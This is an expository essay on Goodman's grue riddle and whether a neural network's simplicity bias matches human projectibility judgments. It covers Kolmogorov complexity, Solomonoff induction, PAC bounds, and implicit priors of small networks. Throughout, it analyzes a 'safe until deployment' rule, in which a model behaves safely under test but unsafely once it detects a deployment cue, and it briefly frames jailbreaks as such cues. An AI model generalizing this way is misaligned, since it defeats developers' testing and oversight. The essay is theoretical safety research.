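# Whether a neural network's notion of simplicity matches human judgments of projectibility

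## Goodman's riddle and the question it raises about trained networks

The new riddle of induction is the problem of which patterns in past observations people may extend to new cases. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in 1946 and developed it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Neural networks face a similar problem because they must generalize from a limited set of examples, and the examples alone do not determine how. Researchers usually explain how networks generalize by a preference for simple functions. Goodman's riddle challenges this explanation because the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on the terms used to write it. This matters for AI safety because a model with a perfect test record may have learned "behave safely" or "behave safely until deployment", and the second rule might be about as simple for a network as the first.

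### Green, grue and bleen

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify inferences from past to future cases, because anyone who tried would already have to assume that the future resembles the past. He thought people make such inferences out of habit.

Goodman thought this basically correct but incomplete, because people form the habit from some regularities and not from others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son is not evidence that every man in the room is a third son. Both generalizations have the same grammatical form, so grammar cannot explain the difference. Goodman called a predicate projectible if observed cases support extending it to unobserved ones, and the riddle is how to tell which predicates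 are projectible.

Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time *t*, and all of them were green. Goodman introduced two new predicates:

- *x* is *grue* if someone examines *x* before *t* and *x* is green, or no one examines *x* before *t* and *x* is blue.
- *x* is *bleen* if someone examines *x* before *t* and *x* is blue, or no one examines *x* before *t* and *x* is green.

Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is both green and grue, so the notebook fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined after *t*, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue. Anyone can build endless other predicates the same way, each with its own incompatible prediction.

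Goodman's definition doesn't require a stone to change color. A grue emerald that no one examines before *t* may have been blue all along. Many retellings use a simpler version, "green until a certain date and blue afterwards", in which the stones do change. The difference hardly matters for emeralds, but the original definition is closer to the problem with tested models because it depends on whether anyone has examined the thing.

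An obvious objection is that "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 to admit only purely qualitative predicates into inductive reasoning, which would exclude any whose definition refers to a particular time or place. The trouble is that the definitions also run the other way. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the ordinary colors are the ones that need a clause about time:

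- *x* is *green* if someone examines *x* before *t* and *x* is grue, or no one examines *x* before *t* and *x* is bleen.
- *x* is *blue* if someone examines *x* before *t* and *x* is bleen, or no one examines *x* before *t* and *x* is grue.

For things that are either green or blue, let *g* = 1 for green and 0 for blue, and let *u* = 1 if no one examines the thing before *t* and 0 otherwise. "Grue" is then *g* ⊕ *u*, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. Since (*g* ⊕ *u*) ⊕ *u* = *g*, the same operation that turns green into grue also turns grue back into green.

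Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits, faces the same problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) explains Goodman's answer in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" but no words for green and blue, "all emeralds are green" is the more complicated hypothesis. Aaronson is not greatly troubled by this. He compares the grue speaker to a programmer whose language has no multiplication, only the function *F*(*x*, *y*) = 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*. Any normal programmer would switch languages, or define multiplication once in terms of *F* and then forget about *F*. Grue goes "against the grain of the world", in Aaronson's phrase, and why it does so is more a question about the world than about words. That may well be the right attitude for people, who already have the word "green", but it leaves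 open whether another learner's basic terms would fit the world in the same way.

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched because it has often been used in past projections, while "grue" has no such record. Philosophers still disagree about whether this or any other answer succeeds, and some doubt that the riddle is as new as it looks. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) argues that the riddle's novelty depends on the perfect symmetry between the two pairs of definitions, and that this dependence undermines it. Whether or not that argument holds for human science, the symmetry is hard to maintain for a particular neural network. The network has a specific input format and internal structure, so one of two rival rules will generally be easier for it to represent or for training to reach, and researchers can investigate which.

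### What training leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers usually begin by setting the weights at random. They run an example through the network, compare the output with the answer they wanted, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over many examples until the errors are small. The trained network gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that were not among the examples.

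Many functions fit any given set of examples. Suppose a network is trained on the correct yes-or-no answers for 1,000 of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits. Any answers for the other 24 strings are consistent with this data, so 2²⁴ functions, nearly 17 million, fit it perfectly. The network's design does not rule out many of these functions either, since universal approximation theorems show that neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that good performance on new data therefore needs some further explanation.

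The further ingredient is inductive bias. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes that Mitchell's reasoning parallels Hume's and Goodman's. Bias in this sense is necessary for learning rather than a defect, because more than one generalization is always consistent with the examples, and a learner that added nothing to them could repeat them but could not predict anything else.

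For a network, one part of this bias is visible before training starts. Draw the weights at random, note which function the network computes, and repeat many times. The probability that a random draw produces a given function is the network's implicit prior for that function. It matters because of what happens to the odds between two functions that both fit the data. Suppose, as an idealization, that training selected among the fitting functions in proportion to the implicit prior. Then for functions *f* and *h* that both fit the data *D* perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

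P(*f* | *D*) / P(*h* | *D*) = P(*f*) / P(*h*).

The data eliminate every function that gets an example wrong, but they don't change the relative standing of the functions that remain. Real training follows this idealization only roughly, and the step-by-step adjustment of weights adds its own biases, but in both cases the data give no basis for choosing between functions that agree on all of the data.

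A network's simplicity ordering, as the term is used here, ranks functions from most to least favored by its whole inductive bias. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of assigning lengths to descriptions, and so has a "simplicity bias" of some kind. This includes a learner that projects grue. Saying that networks favor simple functions therefore tells us little until we specify the ordering, and it gives us no reason to think they won't project grue until we compare that ordering with the human one.

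Philosophers and computer scientists have explicitly connected Goodman's riddle to neural networks. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) brought the riddle into the discussion of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a clear illustration, in which a network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The engineers want the network to learn *x*, but *y* is always 0 in training, so *x* ⊕ *y* gives the same answers there. On images with a yellow pixel, *x* ⊕ *y* labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

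Aaronson and colleagues observe that a neural network can represent the two rules nearly equally easily. The classic guarantees of learning theory do not help, because they assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and images with yellow pixels do not. Even when the training data, test data and available hypotheses are fixed, success depends on which hypotheses the learning algorithm favors by default. Aaronson and colleagues add that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail on the yellow pixel. If that is right, real networks already rank hypotheses as humans do in easy cases, but how far this agreement extends is an open question.

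### Examined emeralds and tested behavior

A developer who trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests wants it to learn to behave safely on every input, which is the intended generalization. A model that follows the safe-until-deployment rule also behaves safely on every tested input, but it behaves differently once an input contains a deployment cue, which is any feature that distinguishes real use from training and testing. The cue might be a date later than any in the training data or a live connection to a bank's payment system.

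This case has the same structure as Goodman's riddle. Let *s* = 1 when the model acts safely, and *c* = 1 when the input contains a deployment cue. The intended rule is *s* = 1 on every input. The safe-until-deployment rule is *s* ⊕ *c* = 1 on every input, which means the model acts safely without the cue and unsafely with it. In a vocabulary that took *s* ⊕ *c* as basic, the dangerous model would be uniform and the safe model would be the one that switches. As long as no test contains the cue, each passed test is an instance of both rules, just as each green emerald in the notebook is also grue. By the odds formula above, a thousand more tests of the same kind would not change the relative odds of the two rules.

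Developers can eliminate many of these rules by putting the corresponding cue into the tests, but some inputs can't be tested. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the central difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers want a model to reject an option that would let it cause a catastrophe, but they cannot test it with the real option, because a model that failed the test would cause the catastrophe. They have to rely on its behavior with safe inputs and hope that this carries over to dangerous ones. Other inputs don't exist yet, such as genuine news that someone has cured cancer.

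The parallel is imperfect. Goodman's predicate depends on whether anyone has examined the stone, which need not leave any mark on it. A model can respond only to its input, so it can follow the safe-until-deployment rule only if that input contains a detectable sign that the model is in use.

People also view the two cases differently. No one worries that emeralds are grue, but people are known to behave well only while they are watched, and an employer takes that possibility seriously with a new hire on probation. Yet Carlsmith remarks that one can be quite confident that a best friend would not commit murder given the chance, even if the friend has never had the chance. People evidently judge untested conduct by more than the tests someone has passed.

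In January 2025 the philosopher Marcus Arvan took a more radical position in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, arguing that developers can never know whether a language model has learned a misaligned interpretation of its goals until it misbehaves, and that safety testing gives at best an illusion of having solved the problem. The riddle supports part of this, since consistency with test results cannot single out the safe rule. But past observations of emeralds cannot single out "green" either, and almost everyone still regards that prediction as reasonable. The argument leaves out how probable the rules are. Even if infinitely many conditional rules fit the tests, an inductive bias can give them a small or a large total share of the probability, and that share depends on how the bias orders the rules rather than on how many there are.

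### The question, and two others close to it

The question is how closely a trained network's simplicity ordering agrees with people's ordering of pairs such as "safe" and "safe until deployment".

The question of whether simple hypotheses tend to be true belongs to Hume's riddle. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato distinguishes Hume's problem, which is why an inductive statement should turn out true, from Goodman's, which is why people treat some statements as legitimate conjectures and reject others supported by the same data. In Scorzato's view, demanding that an answer to Goodman also guarantee future success falls back into Hume's problem. Even if people and networks agreed in projecting green, emeralds found after *t* could still be blue.

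A network's inductive bias helps decide which rule the trained network follows, whereas a gemologist's preference for "green" has no effect on the emeralds. If the bias favors the safe-until-deployment rule, training produces a model that follows that rule. "Safe" is the right answer because it is what the developers meant, whether or not nature tends toward simplicity.

The other related question is whether a particular model is safe. Agreement between the orderings would not guarantee that it is. Carlsmith points out that developers may reward a model for lies they fail to detect. A network that generalized from those rewards exactly as a person would might then learn to lie. A model could also be safe even if the orderings disagreed. If a network's bias favored a rule that depended on the date, but its developers had trained it on convincing examples with later dates, the data would have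 excluded that rule despite the bias.

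## How the choice of description language decides which hypothesis is simplest

Two ways of writing hypotheses can look equally reasonable yet lead to opposite predictions from the same data, as an example with just two emeralds shows.

### Two emeralds

Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, imagines an observer who will look at two emeralds, each of them green or blue. The possible sequences are GG, GB, BG and BB. The observer starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each sequence before any observation, and this prior already fixes every later prediction. If the first emerald is green, only GG and GB are left, so

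P(second green | first green) = P(GG) / (P(GG) + P(GB)).

An observer who wants to assume nothing might give each sequence a probability of 1/4. The formula then gives 1/2, the same probability the observer gave before looking. With the same kind of prior over 100 emeralds, an observer who has seen 99 green ones still gives the last one a 1/2 chance of being green.

To learn anything, the observer has to favor some sequences over others. One natural way is to treat each possible number of green emeralds as equally likely, which gives 1/3 each to "both green", "both blue" and "one of each". GB and BG split the 1/3 for "one of each" equally, so each gets 1/6. Seeing a green emerald first now raises the chance that the second is green from 1/2 to 2/3.

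An observer who thinks in grue and bleen can reason in the same way. Here an emerald is grue if it is green and comes first or blue and comes second, and bleen otherwise. GB is a pair of grue emeralds, BG is a pair of bleen ones, and GG and BB have one of each kind. If this observer considers zero, one and two grue emeralds equally likely, seeing a green emerald first lowers the chance that the second is green to 1/3.

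| Prior | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance of a second green after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence equally likely | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Every count of green equally likely | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Every count of grue equally likely | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors give each emerald a 1/2 chance of being green at the start, so none favors a color. The last two both favor uniform sequences but differ in which sequences count as uniform.

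A standard way to defend the ordinary prior is to require exchangeability, meaning that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Suppose only the first observation counts as early. The grue prior then meets the requirement for two emeralds, because GB and BG are equally likely, but not for three. GBB is a run of three grue emeralds and has probability 1/4, while BBG has probability 1/12, even though both contain one green emerald and two blue ones. But someone could just as well require that the order of grue and bleen not affect the probability, which would exclude the ordinary prior instead.

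Neth considers preferring the ordinary requirement on grounds that don't depend on anyone's vocabulary, namely that the observer is sampling at random and an emerald's color has nothing to do with when someone looks at it. This is very plausible for emeralds, but developers who assumed it of a model under test would be assuming the answer to their own question, which is whether the model's behavior depends on being tested.

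Exchangeable priors are also too crude for most learning. After GBGBGBGB, a person would start to expect the alternation to continue. An exchangeable prior ignores order, so under the "count of green" prior the probability that the next one is green stays near 1/2 however long the alternation lasts. Learning such patterns requires a prior over patterns, and the usual proposal is to rank them by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

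### Program length

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer if someone gives it a suitable interpreter, which is a program that translates the other computer's instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* on a universal machine *U* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x*:

K_U(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : *U* prints *x* when it runs *p* }.

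A million alternations of G and B have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list prints them.

The definition mentions a machine, so it seems to have the same trouble as "green" and "grue". The invariance theorem is the standard reply. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *k* such that

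|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *k* for every string *x*.

The bound holds because a program for *V* can run on *U* with an interpreter for *V* in front of it, so the complexity of *x* on *U* exceeds its complexity on *V* by at most the length of that interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and *k* is the length of the longer interpreter. Because *k* doesn't depend on *x*, the choice of machine matters less per symbol as strings get longer.

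The theorem is much less useful for choosing between two given hypotheses. Suppose one is shorter than the other by *d* bits on *U*. Moving to *V* can lengthen the shorter one by up to *k* bits and shorten the longer one by up to *k*, so the theorem guarantees the ranking only if *d* is greater than 2*k*. Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix a string before choosing the machines, the difference between its complexities on the two machines can be arbitrarily large.

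It is easy to build a universal machine on which grue is the simplest hypothesis. Given any universal machine *U*, we can define a machine *V* that first reads one bit of its program. If the bit is 0, *V* prints the grue sequence, which is green up to time *t* and blue afterwards. If the bit is 1, *V* runs the rest of the program on *U*. *V* is still universal, and the shortest program for every other sequence is just one bit longer than on *U*. But the grue sequence now has a one-bit program, shorter than that of any rival. *V* seems contrived, but that judgment depends on a prior view about which machines are natural, which the invariance theorem does not provide.

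The safe-until-deployment rule fits this pattern closely. A program for *s* ⊕ *c* can run the program for *s*, run a detector for the cue *c*, and combine the two answers. The same method recovers *s* from *s* ⊕ *c*. The shortest programs for the two rules therefore differ in length by at most the length of the detector, plus a few bits to combine the answers. An interpreter for a practical programming language takes thousands of lines, while a check for a date takes one. So for simple cues, the difference is far too small for us to tell from the invariance theorem which rule is shorter.

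Program length is also only one of many possible measures of simplicity, because any prior at all defines one. Give each hypothesis *h* a code of length

L(*h*) = −log₂ P(*h*),

rounded up to a whole number of bits. A hypothesis with probability 1/8 gets three bits, and probable hypotheses get short codes. Applied to the two emeralds, the "count of green" prior gives two bits each to GG and BB and three each to GB and BG. One suitable code is 00 for GG, 01 for BB, 100 for GB and 101 for BG. The "count of grue" prior gives the same four codewords, but the short ones go to GB and BG. Each observer can truthfully claim to prefer the simplest sequence that fits.

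### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a complete method of prediction based on program length. In this method, a universal machine runs a program made of random coin flips, and M(*x*) is the probability that its output begins with *x*. A particular program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ, so strings with short programs are more probable. The method predicts the next bit after *x* by comparing M(*x*1) with M(*x*0).

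The result amounts to a weighted vote among all programs that make predictions. A predictor that gave probability *p* to what happened has a log loss of −log₂ *p* bits. On every possible sequence, the vote's total loss exceeds that of a program with weight *w* by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. For a program with weight 1/1024, that is 10 bits in all, even over an endless sequence. A bad choice of universal machine lowers the weights of some useful programs, which raises this bound, but only by a finite amount.

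For grue-like rules, the timing of that extra loss matters. A predictor that always expects green and one that expects green only until *t* have identical records before *t*, so the data don't change their relative weights. Ignoring all other predictors, suppose the machine gives the grue predictor 1,000 times the weight of the green one. The learner then assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the first emerald after *t* being blue. If the emerald is green, the learner loses about 10 bits, drops grue, and predicts well from then on. That loss is trivial over a lifetime of emeralds. But for a model with access to a power grid, the first mistake after *t* could be the one that developers most wanted to prevent, and a bound on total loss doesn't rule it out.

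Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction can serve as a standard for real learners. No computer can carry it out exactly, and no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The argument for the second claim goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

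Advocates reply that real systems can approximate the ideal. But any computable method, including a learner that projects grue, counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limits. As Sterkenburg summarizes it, Neth's earlier paper *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) argues that defenders can answer the complaint about computability by turning to approximations, or the complaint about the choice of machine by saying that all choices converge in the long run. They can't do both, because two computable approximations need not converge.

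Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity contributes to the theory's success. Solomonoff's method is reliable because it gives every rival some positive weight, which it could do even if the weights didn't follow program length. Sterkenburg recommends giving up on a universal prior and examining which bias a given algorithm has and what kind of data that bias suits. This seems right for comparing networks with people, since an ideal that is compatible with nearly any finite behavior is no help in predicting what a particular network will project.

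### A small class for every function

In statistical learning theory, Occam's razor means choosing from a small class of hypotheses rather than ranking individual ones, because a member of a small class is unlikely to fit the data by luck. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland use a small example to show that the choice of description language matters here too.

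Let *f* be an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. The learner sees that *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11, and has to guess *f*(0). There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess

f₁(*x*) = *x*,

which gives 0. But another function also fits:

f₂(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) (mod 19),

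where "mod 19" means taking the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ on everything the learner has seen. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so f₂ predicts 9. The added product has the same role as the deployment cue in *s* ⊕ *c*, since it vanishes on all of the tests and matters only elsewhere.

One might object that f₂ is a cubic, and that there are 19⁴ = 130,321 cubics of this kind (counting those whose leading coefficients are zero), so that one of them was bound to fit. The function f₁ comes from the much smaller class of straight lines *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, which has 19² = 361 members. But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361, namely all functions of the form

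*x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ (mod 19).

This class looks rigged because someone built it with f₂ in mind, but formally neither class is more basic than the other. Adding the fixed term *x*³ − 4*x*² to every line gives the second class, and subtracting it gives back the lines. A learner restricted to lines does badly if the true function is f₂, as does a learner restricted to the second class if it is f₁. A general preference for low-degree polynomials can also fail. The function that rounds *x* down to the nearest multiple of 10 is simple to state, but low-degree polynomials fit it poorly.

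Past experience alone can't justify the preference for lines either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born to compute one function. Every day the creatures receive a number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. But if the original population contained all functions in equal proportion, the survivors do no better than chance when they receive a new number on the fourth day. Natural selection can strengthen a bias that the original population already had, but it can't create one.

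Several writers accept that a preference for one description language can't come from the data, but still argue that one language, or one family of languages, is better justified than the rest.

### Grue as a small effect

Aaronson gives the most optimistic reading of the learning-theory result. In its basic form, due to Leslie Valiant, a learner chooses from a finite class H that contains the true rule. To have probability at least 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits the data errs on at most a fraction ε of future cases, the learner needs

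*m* = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

random examples. If 20 bits are enough to name any rule in the class, and both ε and δ are 1 percent, this comes to about 1,850 examples. For 40-bit rules it is about 3,230. The amount of data grows only in proportion to the length of the descriptions, and Aaronson takes this as something close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann disputed this kind of argument in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), and the two classes of 361 show one reason for caution, because the formula contains the size of the class and nothing about which rules are in it.

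Aaronson then asks how much vocabulary can affect the way the longest description a learner might need grows with *n*, the number of bits in each input. A language with "grue" and "bleen" but no ordinary color words might make descriptions ten times longer. If the language allows definitions, the speaker can define "green" once and reuse it, which adds only a fixed number of bits. Either way, descriptions that grew slowly with *n* still grow slowly. But some descriptions can become exponentially longer in a language with less expressive power, such as one that limits how deeply expressions can nest. Aaronson compares this to someone who has never heard of differential equations, and who might find Newton's mechanics as unwieldy as Ptolemy's epicycles. A change of vocabulary wouldn't close that person's gap in mathematical ability.

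Aaronson concludes that grue is a "small-*n* effect", which fades as learning problems get more complicated. Two learners with different vocabularies but equal expressive power need roughly similar amounts of data to learn a complex subject. But Aaronson grants that vocabulary could still matter for predicting the color of emeralds, and the same applies to predicting the behavior of tested models. However complicated safe behavior is to describe, the safe-until-deployment rule differs from the always-safe rule only by a clause about the cue. As the policy grows from a thousand bits to a billion, a ten-bit clause becomes a negligible part of the total. But in a prior based on length, the odds stay at about 2¹⁰ to 1 in favor of whichever rule doesn't need the clause.

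Valiant's guarantee doesn't help with the cue either, because it assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Aaronson calls this assumption the theory's most serious drawback. The theorem measures error on that distribution, so if the cue never appears in it, the safe-until-deployment rule has an error rate of zero.

### Theories that answer to measurements

Scorzato looks for an asymmetry between green and grue in whether anyone could use a language that treats grue as basic. The argument starts from an extreme version of Goodman's trick. One can collect all the assumptions of any theory, however complicated, into a single symbol Ξ, defined so that the theory is true exactly when Ξ = 0. The theory is then one very short equation. If such rewriting is always allowed, every theory is equally simple.

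Scorzato's answer is that a theory must also list the quantities that people can measure directly, together with the precision of each measurement, and that nobody can choose these as freely as words. One direct measurement gives a central value and a margin of error, and the margin must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. A thermometer may read 20 degrees give or take 1. A single reading of "either 19 to 21 or 29 to 31" doesn't count as a direct measurement. (The idea adapts Peter Gärdenfors's view that natural properties form convex regions in a conceptual space.)

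Suppose an instrument measures an emerald's color very close to time *t*, with slight uncertainty about both the color and the time. On a plot of color against time, the possible values fill one small box. On a plot of grueness against time, they fill two separate boxes, because a green stone is grue just before *t* and bleen just after. The instrument measured color and time, and someone calculated grueness from them.

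Scorzato argues that a device claimed to detect grue directly must either be less precise than an ordinary color meter or rely on a new physical quantity, which the theory would then have to include. The theory that "all emeralds are grue" therefore ends up less accurate or longer. Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest logically and empirically equivalent formulation, where empirical equivalence requires the same measurable quantities with the same precision. Kolmogorov complexity has no such restriction, so a suitable machine can make any single theory short.

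Another example is closer to the problem of conditional behavior. According to a German joke, the city of Bielefeld does not exist, and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer has to make two assumptions, that people in general rarely lie and that supposed residents of Bielefeld always do. The believer could shorten this by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those residents and saying only that Ξ-people rarely lie. But if scientists used that word throughout science, every survey on every subject would have to record whether each respondent had ever lived in Bielefeld. Nobody has such records, so the short version of the theory can't be as accurate as the ordinary one.

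Scorzato's argument is a substantial reply to Goodman as far as human science goes. It explains, without appealing to habit, why "green" and "grue" are not interchangeable for people with color meters and clocks. These people can still determine whether something is grue, and the argument shows only that doing so takes an extra step.

A learner that can tell tests from deployment already has the equivalent of the clock. The cue is in its input, often as plainly as a date in a line of text, so the learner doesn't have the believer in Bielefeld's problem of missing records. "Safe until deployment" still requires the extra step, and Scorzato's rule would reject it as needlessly long if the learner measured "safe" directly. But a language model receives text and has to compute both "safe" and "safe until deployment" from it in many steps. The convexity of direct measurements doesn't determine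 which computation is shorter. Scorzato's rule also describes which theories scientists accept, and a training process need not select in the same way.

### Accessibility from where the learner stands

Ebtekar and colleagues propose that a learner should favor what is accessible, meaning what it can reach with a short instruction given everything it already has, and they give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. For example, someone can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing out the whole play, by giving a compressed file to a reader with the right software, by giving a download command to a reader with an internet connection, or by writing "Text of Hamlet" to a reader who knows where to find a copy. Each instruction is shorter than the one before but relies on the reader having more. A learner's information vantage point is the information it possesses.

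Formally, they give a universal machine access to a second tape *q* that holds all of this information, such as a snapshot of the internet. M(*x*; *q*) is the probability that a random program with access to *q* produces output beginning with *x*, and K(*x*; *q*) = −log₂ M(*x*; *q*) measures how many bits it takes to describe *x* given *q*. If *q* contains interpreters for other programming languages, a program can call any of them using a short address. The choice of the underlying machine then hardly matters, since a learner with access to a better language can use it.

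They then prove a bound on regret, which is how much more the method loses than some rival predictor with code *p*. On any data *x*,

regret ≤ K(*x*; *q*) − K(*x*; *p*, *q*) + constant.

The difference on the right is the number of bits that the rival's code would save in describing the data, beyond what *q* already provides. If the data are 1,000 random bits and the rival's code contains the first 300, the rival can beat *q* by about 300 bits. A second theorem shows that no short program, even a randomized one, can reliably create such information about the data. A practical learner therefore has no way to construct a predictor that does much better than *q*.

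This gives a reason to prefer f₁ to f₂ that doesn't depend on how the formulas look. It is easy to write a method that settles on f₁ after seeing only *f*(4) = 4, but nobody could have written one that singled out f₂ before seeing all three examples, since f₂'s formula contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11. The same reasoning excludes many grue-like rules. After a run of *n* zeros, the probability the method assigns to the next bit being 1 shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, because a rival hypothesis that predicts a switch at exactly that point needs extra information to specify it. An emerald hypothesis with an arbitrary switching date has the same disadvantage.

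A deployment cue is rarely arbitrary in this way. The rule "behave safely unless this is real use" needs only a pointer to the distinction between tests and real use, not the number of tests. That pointer is short for any learner whose vantage point includes the distinction. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that for a pretrained model *q* may include the training data, or the weights that represent it. A model trained on much of the internet has seen a lot of writing about both safe conduct and how people test AI systems, so both rules become short to describe, and the theorem doesn't determine which is shorter.

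If the long run of zeros is stored in *q* and the learner treats a new situation as the start of a new sequence, the probability it gives to an initial 1 never falls below some fixed positive level, however long the stored run was. This is because the learner is now compared with rivals that are scored only on the new sequence. If a learner recognized deployment as a new episode, further tests of the old kind would therefore not push its probability of a change down to zero.

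The bound also holds only for log loss, which lets an uncertain learner hedge. The guarantee fails if the learner must commit to one answer each time and is scored by its number of mistakes. On some sequences, the method gets every bit wrong, while a trivial rival that always answers 0 or always answers 1 is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues regard such sequences as unnatural, but an agent that takes irreversible actions has to commit to a single answer in the same way.

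They acknowledge the gap with "saferous" behavior, their version of the safe-until-deployment rule. They add that most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) can be understood as introducing such a cue, and they leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

Comparing a neural network with an ideal method of induction can help locate the fault when the network generalizes badly. For example, image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the ideal method would make the same mistake given the same information, a better algorithm won't help, and developers should work out what people know that the classifier doesn't and supply it. If the ideal method would avoid the mistake, the fault is in the network's bias, which comes from its architecture and training and acts as a description language that nobody explicitly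 chose.

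## What a neural network's architecture and training count as simple

A network's implicit prior depends on its parameter-to-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings can produce the same function, so even when every setting is equally likely, functions that more settings produce are more likely.

### A network small enough to count

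We can list every setting of a very small network by hand. The network below is a two-input version of a design that Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) used in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*.

The network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each unit has one weight per input. A weight of 1 means the unit requires that input to be 1, −1 means it requires 0, and 0 means it ignores the input. A unit turns on if all its requirements are met, but stays off if it has none. The network outputs 1 if either unit is on, and a single coin flip determines whether all its outputs are reversed. Four weights with three possible values each, plus the coin, make 3⁴ × 2 = 162 settings. These produce all 16 functions of two inputs, but not equally often.

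| Kind of function | How many functions | Settings for each |
|---|---|---|
| Copies one input, or its opposite | 4 | 18 |
| Outputs 1 in exactly one of the four cases, or in exactly three | 8 | 9 |
| Always 0, or always 1 | 2 | 5 |
| *a* ⊕ *b*, or its opposite | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the inputs are *g* (1 for green) and *u* (1 for unexamined before *t*). Every training example has *u* = 0, and the correct answer is *g*. Four functions fit these examples: "green" (18 parameter settings), "grue", which is *g* ⊕ *u* (4 settings), and "green and examined" and "green or unexamined" (9 settings each). If training picked one of these 40 settings at random, it would produce "green" 45 percent of the time and "grue" 10 percent of the time.

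If the same network receives *r* = *g* ⊕ *u* in place of *g*, the training inputs don't change, because *r* equals *g* whenever *u* is 0. But "grue" now copies an input and has 18 settings, while "green" is *r* ⊕ *u* and has only 4, so the odds reverse. This network therefore breaks the symmetry between green and grue through the format of its inputs, which someone chose before training.

### Seven inputs

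Larger networks have too many settings to list, so researchers sample them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* with Boolean functions of seven bits, which assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven binary digits. There are therefore 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸.

Their main network had ten layers with 40 units each. They drew its weights from a bell curve, ran all 128 inputs through it, rounded each output to 0 or 1, and recorded the list. They did this 100 million times. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, they used a Lempel-Ziv measure. Lempel-Ziv compression scans a string and stores each new fragment in a dictionary, so a repetitive string needs few entries and counts as simple. The implicit prior of a function *f* with complexity K(*f*) roughly obeyed

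P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

for constants *a* and *b*. This is an upper limit: complex functions are always rare, but a simple function can be rare too.

Other researchers had already found this bias toward simple functions, but they could not easily vary it, so the networks' success might have been due to something else. Mingard and colleagues varied it by changing the spread of the initial weights (σ_w). The effect depended on the activation function, the fixed curve through which each unit passes its total input. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, while tanh maps every input to a value between −1 and 1. Raising σ_w from 1 to 8 made the bias much weaker in tanh networks but hardly changed it in ReLU networks.

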